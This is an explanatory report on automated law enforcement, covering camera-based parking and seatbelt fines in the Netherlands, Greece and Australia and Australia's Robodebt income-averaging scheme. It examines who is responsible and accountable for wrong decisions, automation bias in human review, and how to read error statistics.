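# Automated law enforcement and human responsibility for its decisions

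## What automated enforcement is and who is supposed to answer for it

Automated enforcement is the use of a computer system to detect a breach of the law, to decide that the breach occurred, or to impose the consequence. Speed cameras are the form most people know. Public bodies now use computer systems to find uninsured cars, raise debts against people on benefits, flag suspected fraud and identify faces in police photographs. All of these uses can lead to a coercive decision, meaning an official decision to take a person's money, status or liberty, or to use force, without needing their consent.

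When one official makes such a decision by hand, the person affected knows roughly whom to ask about it. When the decision is automated, an agency, a software supplier, whoever keeps the database and perhaps an employee at a screen all have a part in it. Who should answer for a mistake then depends on which part of the work the computer did and on what "answer for" means.

### Four stages of enforcement

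There is no agreed way to divide enforcement into stages. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, treats enforcement as detecting, investigating and prosecuting violations. That division suits an agency that takes companies to court, but many of the decisions discussed here never reach a prosecutor. Four stages fit those decisions better: detecting a possible breach, deciding that it occurred, imposing a consequence, and hearing a challenge from the person affected.

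A parking fine in the Dutch city of Delft can pass through all four. The city describes the procedure in *Parking enforcement using a scanning vehicle* (last changed in July 2026), an entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government algorithms. A contractor drives a car with cameras past the parked vehicles. Software reads each number plate from the photographs and attaches a place and a time. A back-office system checks whether that place lies inside a parking bay on the city's map, then looks the plate up in the National Parking Register, the database of parking permits and payments. If the plate has a right to park there, the system deletes the data. If not, it fetches the photographs from the car and, without any human judgment so far, queues the case for an enforcement officer.

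The officer then decides whether there was a breach. Cameras often miss a disabled person's parking card, and the software may have misread the plate, so the officer studies the photographs and can send a colleague to the spot. The officer can then issue a fine, give a warning or drop the case. If the officer does nothing, the system deletes the data after a set period, currently 72 hours.

Officers impose the fine with one click in their software, and the driver learns of it by post or electronically, often days later, according to *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, of how municipalities use these scan cars. In Dutch law the fine is a tax assessment, so the driver owes the unpaid parking tax plus a charge for costs, which national rules cap at €78.80. A driver who disagrees can object to the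 municipality and, if that fails, go to an administrative court. ParkerenDelft tells drivers in *Objection and appeal* that they must still pay on time if they object, and that it will refund them if the fine is cancelled.

An authority can automate any of these stages and leave the others to people. Of nine Dutch municipalities that told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens how they review scans, four do it entirely from a desk, three send someone when the desk officer is in doubt, and two always send someone. Detection works much the same way in all nine, but in the two that always send someone, the deciding stage is close to what it was when officers patrolled on foot.

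Greece does almost the reverse. Twice a year, according to the business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), the authorities cross-check insurance, inspection, transport and tax records in a system designed to detect violations and issue penalties without human intervention. The latest round produced 32,205 fines worth about €12.5 million against owners whose vehicles showed up as uninsured on 10 March 2026, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Гърция въвежда AI в проверките на автомобили без застраховка*. People first become involved at the fourth stage, when an owner objects. A platform checks the supporting documents and drafts a recommendation to accept or reject the objection, with a numerical reliability score and written reasons. An official takes the final decision and need not give reasons for departing from the draft, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Οχήματα*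 (2026).

The challenger's side of the fourth stage can also be automated. Sevenoaks District Council in England announced a telephone assistant that asks drivers about their fine and helps them decide whether to contest it (*AI help appealing parking fines*, 2023).

### Fixed rules, scores and learned models

Officials and journalists call nearly all automated enforcement "AI". Karanicolas notes that the term is generally shorthand for any machine-based system that does work traditionally requiring human intelligence, whereas "machine learning" is a narrower technical term for algorithms that can improve themselves from training data. Separating three kinds of system makes it easier to work out who is responsible for an error.

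The simplest kind of automated enforcement is a fixed rule run by software. A programmer writes a condition such as "if the register holds no right to park for this plate at this place and time, flag the car", and the computer applies it the same way every time. Anyone with access can read the rule and trace a result back to it. When the result is wrong, either the rule was wrong or the data were. For example, if a driver pays through a parking app but types one letter of the plate wrong, the rule will still flag the car.

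A statistical score is an estimate of how likely something is, based on patterns in past cases. A well-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal justice. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes it as a proprietary 137-point questionnaire that produces a score for the risk of reoffending, without any way for the person scored to see how. A score does not establish that anyone did anything. Someone has to choose the score at which the authority acts, and that choice determines how many innocent people it catches. If an agency accuses everyone whose chance of having committed fraud is 70% or more, then even if the percentages are accurate, thirty out of every hundred people at exactly 70% will be innocent.

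A learned model gets its rule from examples rather than from a programmer. Developers give a program many examples, such as photographs of number plates labelled with the correct characters, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the correct answers. Plate reading and face recognition usually work this way now, as do the language models that draft text. When the model misreads a particular plate, developers can't point to a line of code that caused the error, but they can run the model on cases with known answers and count its mistakes.

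Real systems mix the three. A learned model can produce a score, such as the risk scores that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses for child welfare screening (Santoro, 2026, *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*). A fixed rule can then act on the score. In the Delft fine, a learned model reads the plate and a fixed rule looks it up, but the city's summary puts both under one "image recognition algorithm", and NL Times reported that scan cars use "AI algorithms" to check for payment. The payment check is a database query, so someone who takes it for AI and is fined after mistyping a plate number will look for the fault in the wrong component.

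### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Suppose mud on a number plate makes one character look like another, and the fine goes to a driver who was never there. There are several answers to who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings.

Causal responsibility belongs to anything that helped bring the result about, including the mud, the plate-reading software and the officer's click. Moral responsibility is narrower because it concerns who deserves blame. On the usual view, people deserve blame only if they knew or should have known what they were doing and could have done otherwise. For the officer, that depends on whether the mud was visible in the photograph and whether there was time to look. Role responsibility comes with a position. The municipality has the job of running parking enforcement properly, whoever sits at the screen. Legal liability means having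 to pay compensation or face punishment, and the law can impose it on an organization even if nobody in it behaved badly.

Control over automated enforcement and responsibility for it often fall to different parties. Six of the nine municipalities in the Dutch study's outsourcing table hand the checks, collection, objections and IT to contractors, but the fine is still legally the municipality's decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observes that municipalities which outsource this much lose part of their control over the safeguards while staying responsible for them. Academics use two terms for further mismatches. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer although no person meets the conditions for blame, and a moral crumple zone is a person with little real control who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

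Accountability is different from responsibility. Many languages use one word for both, but Dutch separates *verantwoordelijkheid* (responsibility) from *verantwoording* (giving an account), as the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (2007). The most useful definition here comes from his *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

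The definition requires a particular forum, so openness alone is not accountability. Delft's register entry is public, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to question the city about it. The actor must also explain conduct after the fact, so consulting residents before buying a scan car does not count. Consequences need only be possible, and Bovens includes a minister's resignation and ruinous publicity among them. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can report to a parliament that can. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the loose sense in which people praise an official for being "accountable". The virtue is hard to test for, but one can test for the mechanism by checking which parts of the definition are missing.

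Several forums can review a parking fine, and they examine different conduct. An administrative court looks at a single fine, while a municipal council can question the executive about the whole scheme. In *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* (2026), the Dutch member of parliament Schilder put written questions to ministers in April 2026 about wrongful scan-car fines across the country. Using one forum can rule out another. An English motorist won his appeal at an independent tribunal and then complained that Brighton's council had upheld the penalty despite its own contradictory evidence. In *Brighton & Hove City Council (25 020 550)* (2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman replied that the matter was outside its remit because he had used the tribunal. The Ombudsman therefore could not ask the council why it had defended the penalty.

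Four features make ordinary administrative decisions accountable: a named officer, a legal power, reasons and an appeal. The officer's name identifies who acted. Rules that the Dutch town of Zoetermeer (2025) issued for its tax office require a letter sent under delegated authority to show on whose behalf the signatory acts, along with the signatory's name, function and department. The legal power supplies a standard for judging the decision; Delft cites three articles of the national Local Government Act and its own parking charges order. The reasons explain the decision, and the appeal provides a forum for challenging it. In England a motorist has 28 days to pay or contest a parking penalty, and a council that rejects an informal challenge writes back to explain why, as the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman sets out in *London Borough of Hackney (25 016 392)*.

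Automation can weaken all four even when they formally remain in place. Zoetermeer's rules allow the words "automatically generated" to replace the signature above the officer's name. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that most Dutch parking fines do not tell the driver enough about the scan car's part in the decision. As a result, a driver may not know that there was an algorithm to ask about. According to a government consultation paper on internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch lower house has asked the government to study how the duty to give reasons could change so that every decision states whether it rests on an algorithm or on risk profiling.

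### The human in the loop and automation bias

Authorities that automate part of a coercive decision commonly promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the system's output before it takes effect. In Delft, this person is an enforcement officer, and the city writes that human intervention is always required because the algorithm lacks the full context. Santoro, who disputes the human-in-the-loop idea, says it assumes that responsibility stays with a human as long as a person reviews the outputs or can override them.

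That assumption is weaker if the person tends to agree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes this bias in parking enforcement, where officers come to assume that the technology is nearly always right, pay less attention, and may not notice that the scan car has given them too little information to judge by. The Just Security essay adds an anchoring effect, in which people who see the machine's answer first hold on to it even after learning something that should reduce their trust in it.

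Automation bias matters because the value of a second check depends on its independence from the first. Amsterdam acknowledges in its Algorithm Register entry that a driver can get an undeserved fine when the algorithm and the inspector both misread the same character. With invented figures, if the software misreads one plate in 1,000 and an inspector working independently misses one in 100 of those misreadings, one wrong plate in 100,000 gets through. If the inspector sees the software's reading first and misses half of the misreadings as a result, one in 2,000 gets through, although the procedure would look the same.

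People who study oversight therefore distinguish the presence of a reviewer from meaningful human review, which requires the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful, and European law has its own tests of how much involvement is enough. The Greek official who may reject the platform's draft without giving reasons has at least the authority. Dutch officers who review scans from a desk can also refuse a fine, but they work mainly from still photographs taken in passing, sometimes with the car's colour, model and parking history. Their employers set no time limit, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that they review dozens of images a minute. At two dozen a minute, they would have two and a half seconds for each.

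## Traffic and parking fines issued from camera images

Camera fines start with software sorting through millions of photographs. In the schemes described here, an official looks at the photograph before the fine goes out, and the recipient can contest it afterwards. Governments publish how many fines they issue and sometimes how many they withdraw. It is harder to find out how many fines were wrong, because few recipients contest them.

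### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Roadside cameras in Queensland, Australia, photograph people in passing vehicles to catch drivers holding a phone and anyone not wearing a seatbelt. The penalty can exceed A$1,200 and four demerit points, according to the motoring magazine 4X4 Australia. *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the state's independent auditor, the Queensland Audit Office, traces the programme from photograph to fine using figures for 2024.

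In the first step, a machine-learning model checks each photograph for a possible offence without human involvement. It made about 208.4 million assessments in 2024. One photograph can count twice because the model may assess it for both phones and seatbelts. The model discarded 98.7% of the assessments and left about 2.7 million for people to review. A private company owns and runs the model and the cameras under a contract with the state's Department of Transport and Main Roads.

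The company's own employees make the second check. They see each flagged photograph after software has cropped it to hide irrelevant details and protect people's identities. In 2024 they sent about 137,000 possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury, where two people review each case and decide whether to issue a fine. The office issued about 114,000 fines. A driver who disagrees can go to court.

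These figures are evidence against the worry that people simply approve whatever the machine flags. The contractor's reviewers rejected about 19 flags in 20. The state intends the rejection rate to be high because, according to the Audit Office, sending the contractor many photographs lets people check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves. The revenue officers are in a harder position, since both the software and the contractor have already marked each case they see as a likely offence. Even so, the totals imply that they dropped about 23,000 cases, or 17%.

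It is unclear whether they should have dropped more. The totals show only how much each stage filtered out, although the Audit Office presents them as statistics on the programme's accuracy. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, but the auditors do not report how many, or how many drivers won in court.

The Revenue Office legally decides whether to issue a fine, but the company strongly influences that decision because its model and staff select the photographs that the officers see. The department tries to keep control through performance targets in the contract, weekly audits that compare the software's results with human assessments, and quarterly meetings with the company.

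Since September 2024 Queensland policy has required agencies to assess the ethical risks of every AI system they use. The auditors found that, a year later, nobody had done this for the camera system as a whole, which the department had introduced before the policy. Its earlier privacy assessments had touched on discrimination and accountability, but the auditors concluded that the department did not know whether it had identified all the risks. It also had no central list of its AI systems, and had not checked whether the boards and committees overseeing the cameras met the policy.

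The department accepted the findings and promised a retrospective assessment by 31 December 2025. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, since an agency had to explain itself to an auditor who reports to parliament. But the auditors examined how the department managed risk and did not set out to judge whether the camera system itself was ethical. Their report also gives no remedy to a driver fined by mistake.

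### Dutch scan cars and the half-million estimate

A study of parking scan cars by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, comes closer to estimating how many fines are wrong. The authority sent questions to ten municipalities and received replies from nine that use scan cars. From their figures, it estimated that the country's 40 largest municipalities issue 3 to 5 million fines a year, with €250 to €375 million in charges. It used separate desk research to estimate the number of scans at 250 to 375 million a year.

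Objections to these fines often succeed. In the nine municipalities, every 1,000 scans produced on average 11 fines, two objections and one successful objection. Nationally, the authority estimates that drivers file 500,000 to 750,000 objections a year and that 300,000 to 450,000 succeed, which is about 60% of objections and roughly 10% of all fines. The authority puts the share of unjustified fines at more than 10%, because some people with an unjustified fine never object.

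Newspapers and politicians turned this estimate into half a million unjustified fines a year, a figure that does not appear in the study. The daily AD used it in a headline, and Schilder repeated it in parliamentary questions in April 2026. The figure is a reasonable reading of the study, because 10% of 3 to 5 million fines is 300,000 to 500,000 and the authority thinks the true share is higher. A worked example in the study reaches 750,000, but it assumes that for every driver who objects successfully, another with an unjustified fine does not object. Nobody has measured how many such drivers there are, and the authority notes that a municipality could find out only by checking a sample of uncontested fines.

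A successful objection also does not always mean that the scan car or the officer made a mistake, because the counts for some municipalities include fines annulled for other reasons.

The worked example also shows how municipalities can believe that their systems are nearly perfect. If two of every 1,000 scans end in an unjustified fine, the error rate per scan is 0.2%. But those 1,000 scans produce only 11 fines, so 18% of the fines are unjustified (the study gives 15%). Most drivers have paid for parking, so even rare mistakes about them make up a large share of the few fines issued. Statisticians call that share the false discovery rate. Municipalities tend to quote the accuracy of their plate readers instead, which is usually high but is weak evidence that a particular fine is justified.

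Many errors involve facts that cannot be read from a number plate. The camera car's photographs may not show that someone is unloading or waiting for a passenger, which an officer on foot could see by walking around the vehicle. A disabled person's paper parking card, displayed behind the windscreen, belongs to the person rather than the car, so the plate register does not normally list it. Since 2024, holders have been able to link the card to up to three plates through an app, if they are able to use the government's digital login. Sometimes the records are wrong. If the payment system is down for an update when the camera car passes, a driver who has paid appears not to have paid, so some suppliers repeat the check at night.

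Human reviewers can correct some of these errors from a desk. One supplier adds the car's registered make and colour to the photographs, so a reviewer who sees a blue Volkswagen where the register lists a red Opel knows that the software may have misread the plate. If the camera failed to capture a parking card, however, the municipality has to send someone to check. The study is inconsistent about how many municipalities do this. According to its main text, two of the nine always send an officer, but its appendix lists five that review entirely from a desk and four that send someone only in cases of doubt.

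The study also does not establish that scan cars make a larger share of mistakes than officers on foot. The authority writes in its chapter on scale that its data are too incomplete for that comparison, yet it concludes that scan cars sharply increase the share of unjustified fines, which the survey does not support. Still, one supplier told the authority that a scan car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour, and with that many checks the number of unjustified fines will grow even if the error rate stays the same.

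The speed of automated fining also makes individual mistakes more expensive. Officers used to leave a ticket under the wiper, so a driver could discover a problem the same day. Now cameras may record a car several times before the first letter arrives. One resident gave the municipality a new plate number, which it failed to store properly, and received nine unjustified fines and a wheel clamp. One of the four largest cities allows up to five fines a day for the same vehicle, demands payment within 14 days and may clamp a car with more than five fines outstanding. The authority calculates that a driver there who gets five fines in one day could owe about €1,000 within three weeks.

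A cap on the number of fines would limit this damage. In January 2025, five of the nine municipalities had a cap or an automatic alert. These ranged from a limit of one fine a day to a staff alert at the third fine. Another municipality said it had neither because the citizen was responsible and could contact the municipality. Seven of the nine required drivers to pay while their objection was pending, although a few have since changed this.

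Schilder asked the government what it would do. The interior minister, Heerma (2026), replied in June in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* that this was primarily a matter for local government. He did not know which municipalities used scan cars. He declined to call them to account, saying this would imply a hierarchy that does not exist, and pointed to the data protection authority, local audit offices and the administrative courts.

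Schilder asked whether such a high error rate called for a compulsory check by a person before each fine. Heerma answered that the municipalities in the study already had one, so human checking does not guarantee against mistakes. His inference is sound, because if a person approved every fine, that includes the unjustified ones. This holds whether or not an officer's click is enough to exempt these fines from the European rule on solely automated decisions. It therefore matters what reviewers can see and how long they take, which the minister left to the municipalities. On compensation, he said that municipalities refund a fine once an objection or appeal succeeds. Drivers who paid an unjustified fine without objecting therefore get no refund.

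### Western Australia's withdrawn fines

A similar dispute over numbers broke out in Western Australia in April 2026. The state had begun issuing fines from its new AI-assisted cameras the previous October. The motoring site WhichCar reported that by 17 April the authorities had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines worth more than A$29 million. Drivers requested 3,381 reviews, and the transport department cancelled 2,043 of the fines, worth about A$1.1 million.

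The state's road safety minister, Reece Whitby, defended the cameras on the radio. He said they were saving lives and that the state had withdrawn fewer than 4% of the fines, so "the vast majority of fines are accurate", as quoted by Shepparton News. Critics instead cited the 60% of reviews that ended in a cancellation.

Neither number measures accuracy. Drivers who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to ask for a review, so the 60% comes from a group in which mistakes should be unusually common. The 4% would be the error rate only if everyone with a wrong fine had contested it and every cancelled fine had been wrong. But Smy's *State waives over 1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras* reports that, according to Whitby, the state waived some fines for people who were caught several times in quick succession and had not known about the cameras. Those drivers may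 well have committed the offences.

Someone who disagrees with a single fine might still pay it because contesting it takes too much effort. *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan*, a 2026 article by Lam Giang for the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, describes Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker who nearly lost her licence because a passenger with a neurological disorder was not wearing a seat belt properly. She had three of four fines cancelled, but it took more than two months. The article also reports a state representative's argument that most people had paid because they recognised that they were in the wrong.

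Her case also shows that a fine can be unfair even when the image is accurate. Many of the disputed fines involved passengers, often children, who had slipped the belt under an arm or behind the back. The law holds the driver liable even if the passenger moved the belt only for a moment. The photograph may prove the belt was out of place, but a reviewer can't tell from the photograph whether the driver could have known or done anything about it.

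The department told reporters that an official assesses every image before a fine is sent and again if the driver asks for a review. If so, all 2,043 cancelled fines had passed the first human check. They may have been cancelled because the driver gave new evidence, the second check was more careful, or the official decided to be lenient. The published figures don't separate these reasons, although they would call for different remedies.

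Adelaide, in South Australia, has a parking scheme with a much lower rate of successful challenges. Camera cars detect possible breaches, an officer reviews the photographs at the office, and the council mails the fine. techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026) gives figures for 2024–25, which the table shows alongside those from the Netherlands and Western Australia.

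| Scheme | Fines | Contested | Withdrawn | Share of contested fines withdrawn | Share of all fines withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch scan cars, yearly estimate (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) | 3–5 million | 500,000–750,000 | 300,000–450,000 | about 60% | about 10% |
| Western Australian seatbelt cameras, October 2025 to April 2026 (WhichCar) | 53,890 | 3,381 | 2,043 | 60% | 3.8% |
| Adelaide parking cameras, 2024–25 (techAU) | 31,373 | 2,199 | 563 | 26% | 1.8% |

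The last column is a poor basis for ranking the three schemes, because a scheme that made objections very difficult would also have a low share of withdrawn fines. Dutch drivers contest roughly one fine in six, compared with about one in 15 in the two Australian schemes. The Dutch may get more unjustified fines, or they may find it easier to object.

The South Australian government has proposed a change that would at least help drivers gather evidence. Under the plan, which the premier announced in November 2026, council inspectors would normally have to put the ticket on the car or hand it to the driver, though councils could still use cameras to find possible breaches. Drivers could then photograph the signs and the car's position before leaving, instead of learning about the fine from a letter, which can take two weeks to arrive from Adelaide's council.

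### Accurate cameras without legal authority

A fine can be invalid even when the photograph has been read correctly. In Canberra, roughly 13,000 seatbelt fines came into doubt because the cameras lacked legal authorisation. A person reviewing one of those photographs might have seen an unbelted driver and approved the fine with good reason. Checking the images more carefully would not have revealed that the cameras were unauthorised.

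South Australia's police withdrew 8,383 mobile speed camera fines worth A$4.7 million because they had not tested the cameras when the rules required, according to Tiền Phong's *Hủy hơn 8.000 vé phạt nguội vì sai quy trình vận hành*. Without that test, the readings did not qualify as evidence. The police maintained that the cameras had worked properly and the drivers had been speeding.

The fault was discovered only after the collapse of a court case against a motorcyclist accused of riding at 168 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. It affected tens of thousands of fines. People who had not yet paid benefited, but more than 70,000 who had paid will get no refund, even though their fines rested on the same kind of test.

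Critics in Western Australia have made the same complaint about their state. *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (September 2026) includes an objection that police prosecutors dropped contested fines while people who had paid identical ones received nothing. In both states, people who paid promptly ended up worse off than those who did not.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

Speed limits seem like the easiest laws to automate, since both the limit and the vehicle's speed are numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They used a sensor to record a car's speed during a commute of about an hour, then gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Working separately, each programmer wrote a program to detect violations and issue mock tickets.

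The researchers asked one group of programmers to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. A third group received a written specification that someone with legal knowledge had reviewed. Every program processed the same journey, so differences in the number of tickets came from the programmers' choices.

The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. For example, if a sensor takes one reading a second and a car spends ten minutes slightly over the limit, a program that treats each reading as a separate offence issues 600 tickets. A program that counts the whole stretch as a single offence issues one ticket, and a program that tolerates a small excess issues none. A speed limit sign does not specify which of these is right. A programmer has to decide in advance for everybody, whereas police officers decide as they go along.

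The detailed specification reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. This suggests that much of the problem comes from leaving legal choices to programmers, and that a public authority can make more of those choices itself and write them down. The result does not show how much discretion an authority should keep. The experiment also covered only one drive, the programmers had no legal training, and no agency reviewed their programs before use as it would with a real system. An ordinary roadside camera measures a car at a single point, which removes some of the ambiguity about when one offence ends and another begins.

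Public authorities have made different choices about how many fines to impose. Among Dutch municipalities with a fixed daily limit, the maximum number of fines for one parked car ranges from one to five a day. Western Australia issued several fines to some drivers in quick succession, then waived a number of them after changing its view of how many penalties the same conduct deserved.

### The case for cameras

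Cameras can enforce rules on a larger scale than patrols can. Dutch municipalities use scan cars because a higher chance of getting caught should persuade more people to pay for parking, which discourages driving into crowded centres. Cameras that detect seatbelt and phone violations are meant to improve safety. Australian authorities reported that after similar cameras were introduced earlier, driving without a seatbelt fell by more than 85%, phone use by 88% and speeding by 51%, according to Interia's *Nowe fotoradary nie mają litości. Kontrolują także pasażerów*, an article on a Polish motoring site.

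These falls are large and would be hard to explain if the cameras had no effect on drivers. But the authorities' own before-and-after figures include no comparison with similar roads that had no cameras. Some drivers may have changed their behaviour only where they knew there was a camera. The figures also do not measure deaths or injuries, though fewer offences should mean fewer deaths.

Another argument is that speed cameras are fairer because they react to speed, while a police officer choosing which car to stop may be influenced by the driver's race. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024), Wenfei Xu and colleagues compared the racial composition of drivers on particular Chicago streets with that of drivers ticketed by speed cameras and drivers stopped by police.

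The researchers used location data from mobile phones to estimate which neighbourhoods a street's drivers came from, and used the racial make-up of those neighbourhoods to estimate that of the drivers. Comparing tickets with the city's resident population would have been misleading because the people who drive on a street may not live near it. On streets where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of police stops.

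That is good evidence that cameras avoid some of the disparity in police stops, though it does not show how much of the disparity comes from officers' bias. Police stop cars for many reasons besides speeding, including broken lights and suspected crimes, so the two kinds of enforcement target different conduct. The estimates of who was driving also depend on neighbourhood averages and on data from people whose phones share their location. If drivers from a mixed neighbourhood differ from its residents as a whole, the estimate will be wrong.

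The study also takes the location of the cameras as given. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority-Black and Hispanic ZIP codes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Both findings can be true, because a camera may ticket the drivers who pass it in fair proportion while the city places more cameras on roads that Black residents use, or builds wider roads in their neighbourhoods that encourage speeding. Reviewing the photographs will not correct those decisions, which city officials make before the cameras operate.

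## Robodebt: welfare debts raised by income averaging in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used averaged earnings to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Its Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, spread each person's yearly earnings evenly over the year. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had declared while on benefits, the department treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person could show otherwise.

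Robodebt was the public's name for an unlawful scheme that officials called by several names, including Online Compliance Intervention. Government papers since examined in a public inquiry, a class action and an anti-corruption investigation make it possible to trace who had been told about the legal problem and what they did next.

### How an average became a debt

Centrelink pays benefits by the fortnight, and people who earn more in a fortnight receive less. The tax office, however, gave the department employers' figures for a whole year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the department used these figures. The department divided the yearly figure among the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight, and asked the person to explain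 any difference. If the person could not, the department demanded repayment of any benefit that the higher income would have ruled out.

A person might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose their job, and live on benefits from January to June. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so the tax record shows A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Period | Actual earnings per fortnight | Declared to Centrelink | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
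|---|---|---|---|
| July to December (13 fortnights) | A$2,000 | not on benefits | A$1,000 |
| January to June (13 fortnights) | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000 |

This person has declared everything correctly but appears to have hidden A$13,000. The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule, recipients lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above A$100 a fortnight. Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would then reduce each payment by A$450, producing a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, even though the person owes nothing.

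Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It can also work for people who change jobs, if their employment dates are recorded correctly. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the system averaged income over "the relevant employment period". If the tax record showed that the job in the example ended in December, the false debt would disappear. But correct dates do not help a casual worker whose shifts change from week to week. Glenn pointed out that averaging sometimes worked in a recipient's favour, but it could also inflate a debt.

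People on benefits are particularly likely to have irregular earnings. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, writing on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, gives the example of students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. The government had reason to know this. The welfare law scholar Terry Carney points out that its departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of stable income (Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

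### The checks that officers stopped making

The department had compared Centrelink records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to Glenn, the older procedure turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, which officers ranked by risk before investigating roughly 20,000. They could use legal powers to get information directly from employers. In the example, the employer's pay records would have settled the case by showing that the job had ended.

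The department said it couldn't afford to investigate the other 280,000 by hand. Under the new system, it stopped using its powers to question employers, which had been the expensive part, and recipients had to supply the evidence themselves. Software sent the letters and did much of the calculation. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as before. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary of the planning papers, the government hoped to save about A$1 billion.

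A recipient who wanted to correct the average had to enter their earnings for each fortnight online. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. The first letters did not give the compliance team's phone number, and people who rang the general Centrelink line waited a long time for staff who often did not understand the system. If someone did not reply, or gave incomplete earnings, the software filled in the missing fortnights with averages.

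Lawyers call this a reversal of the onus of proof. Normally an agency that claims a debt has to show that the debt exists. Here the department had only an inference, which it treated as a debt if the recipient did not respond. In that case the system also automatically added a 10% recovery fee, which would add A$585 to the debt in the example.

By law, the fee applied only to people who had no reasonable excuse for misreporting their income. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme objected that the department had no evidence for this either. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, it wrote that the department could charge a penalty only if it concluded that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. The department could not establish this by averaging income.

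The scheme lacked somebody whose job was to find out what the person had earned in each fortnight. The Royal Commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But according to Glenn's chronology, for about a year from July 2015, before the online system was ready, department staff went through 100,000 discrepancies by manually applying the same approach that the software would later automate. Having a person approve each debt would not have been enough, because an officer who checks the division and approves the result will also approve the false debt of A$5,850.

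### Four years of warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, a separate department in charge of welfare policy, obtained legal advice that using averages to work out entitlements might not be consistent with social security law. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services sent its proposal to the social services minister, Scott Morrison. The Royal Commission read the proposal as acknowledging that averaging would require a change in the law and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly earnings.

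A month later a Cabinet committee approved the scheme as one of 51 budget proposals in the social services portfolio. The paper the committee received did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle.

By the end of 2016, journalists, welfare groups and recipients were complaining about inaccurate debts, and some people suggested that the method was illegal. Whiteford was among those who warned about the scheme in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it while the Ombudsman investigated.

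Glenn's report of April 2017 criticised the letters, the website, staff training and the recovery fee, but on the central question he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". That condition makes the finding much less reassuring. In the example, the department has only the figure of A$26,000 for the year and a record of no declared earnings from January to June, so a debt of A$5,850 would count as accurate.

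Glenn also dismissed a figure that critics had been using as an error rate. The department had dropped about 20% of cases after hearing from the recipient, and he replied that the older manual procedure had produced a similar share. He was right that a dropped inquiry is different from a wrong debt, but the 20% covers only people who responded. When someone didn't respond, an officer following the manual procedure could still ask the employer, whereas Robodebt raised a debt against them.

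The department resumed the scheme after the Ombudsman's report. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that officials had misled his office during the investigation, and in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of them had done so intentionally.

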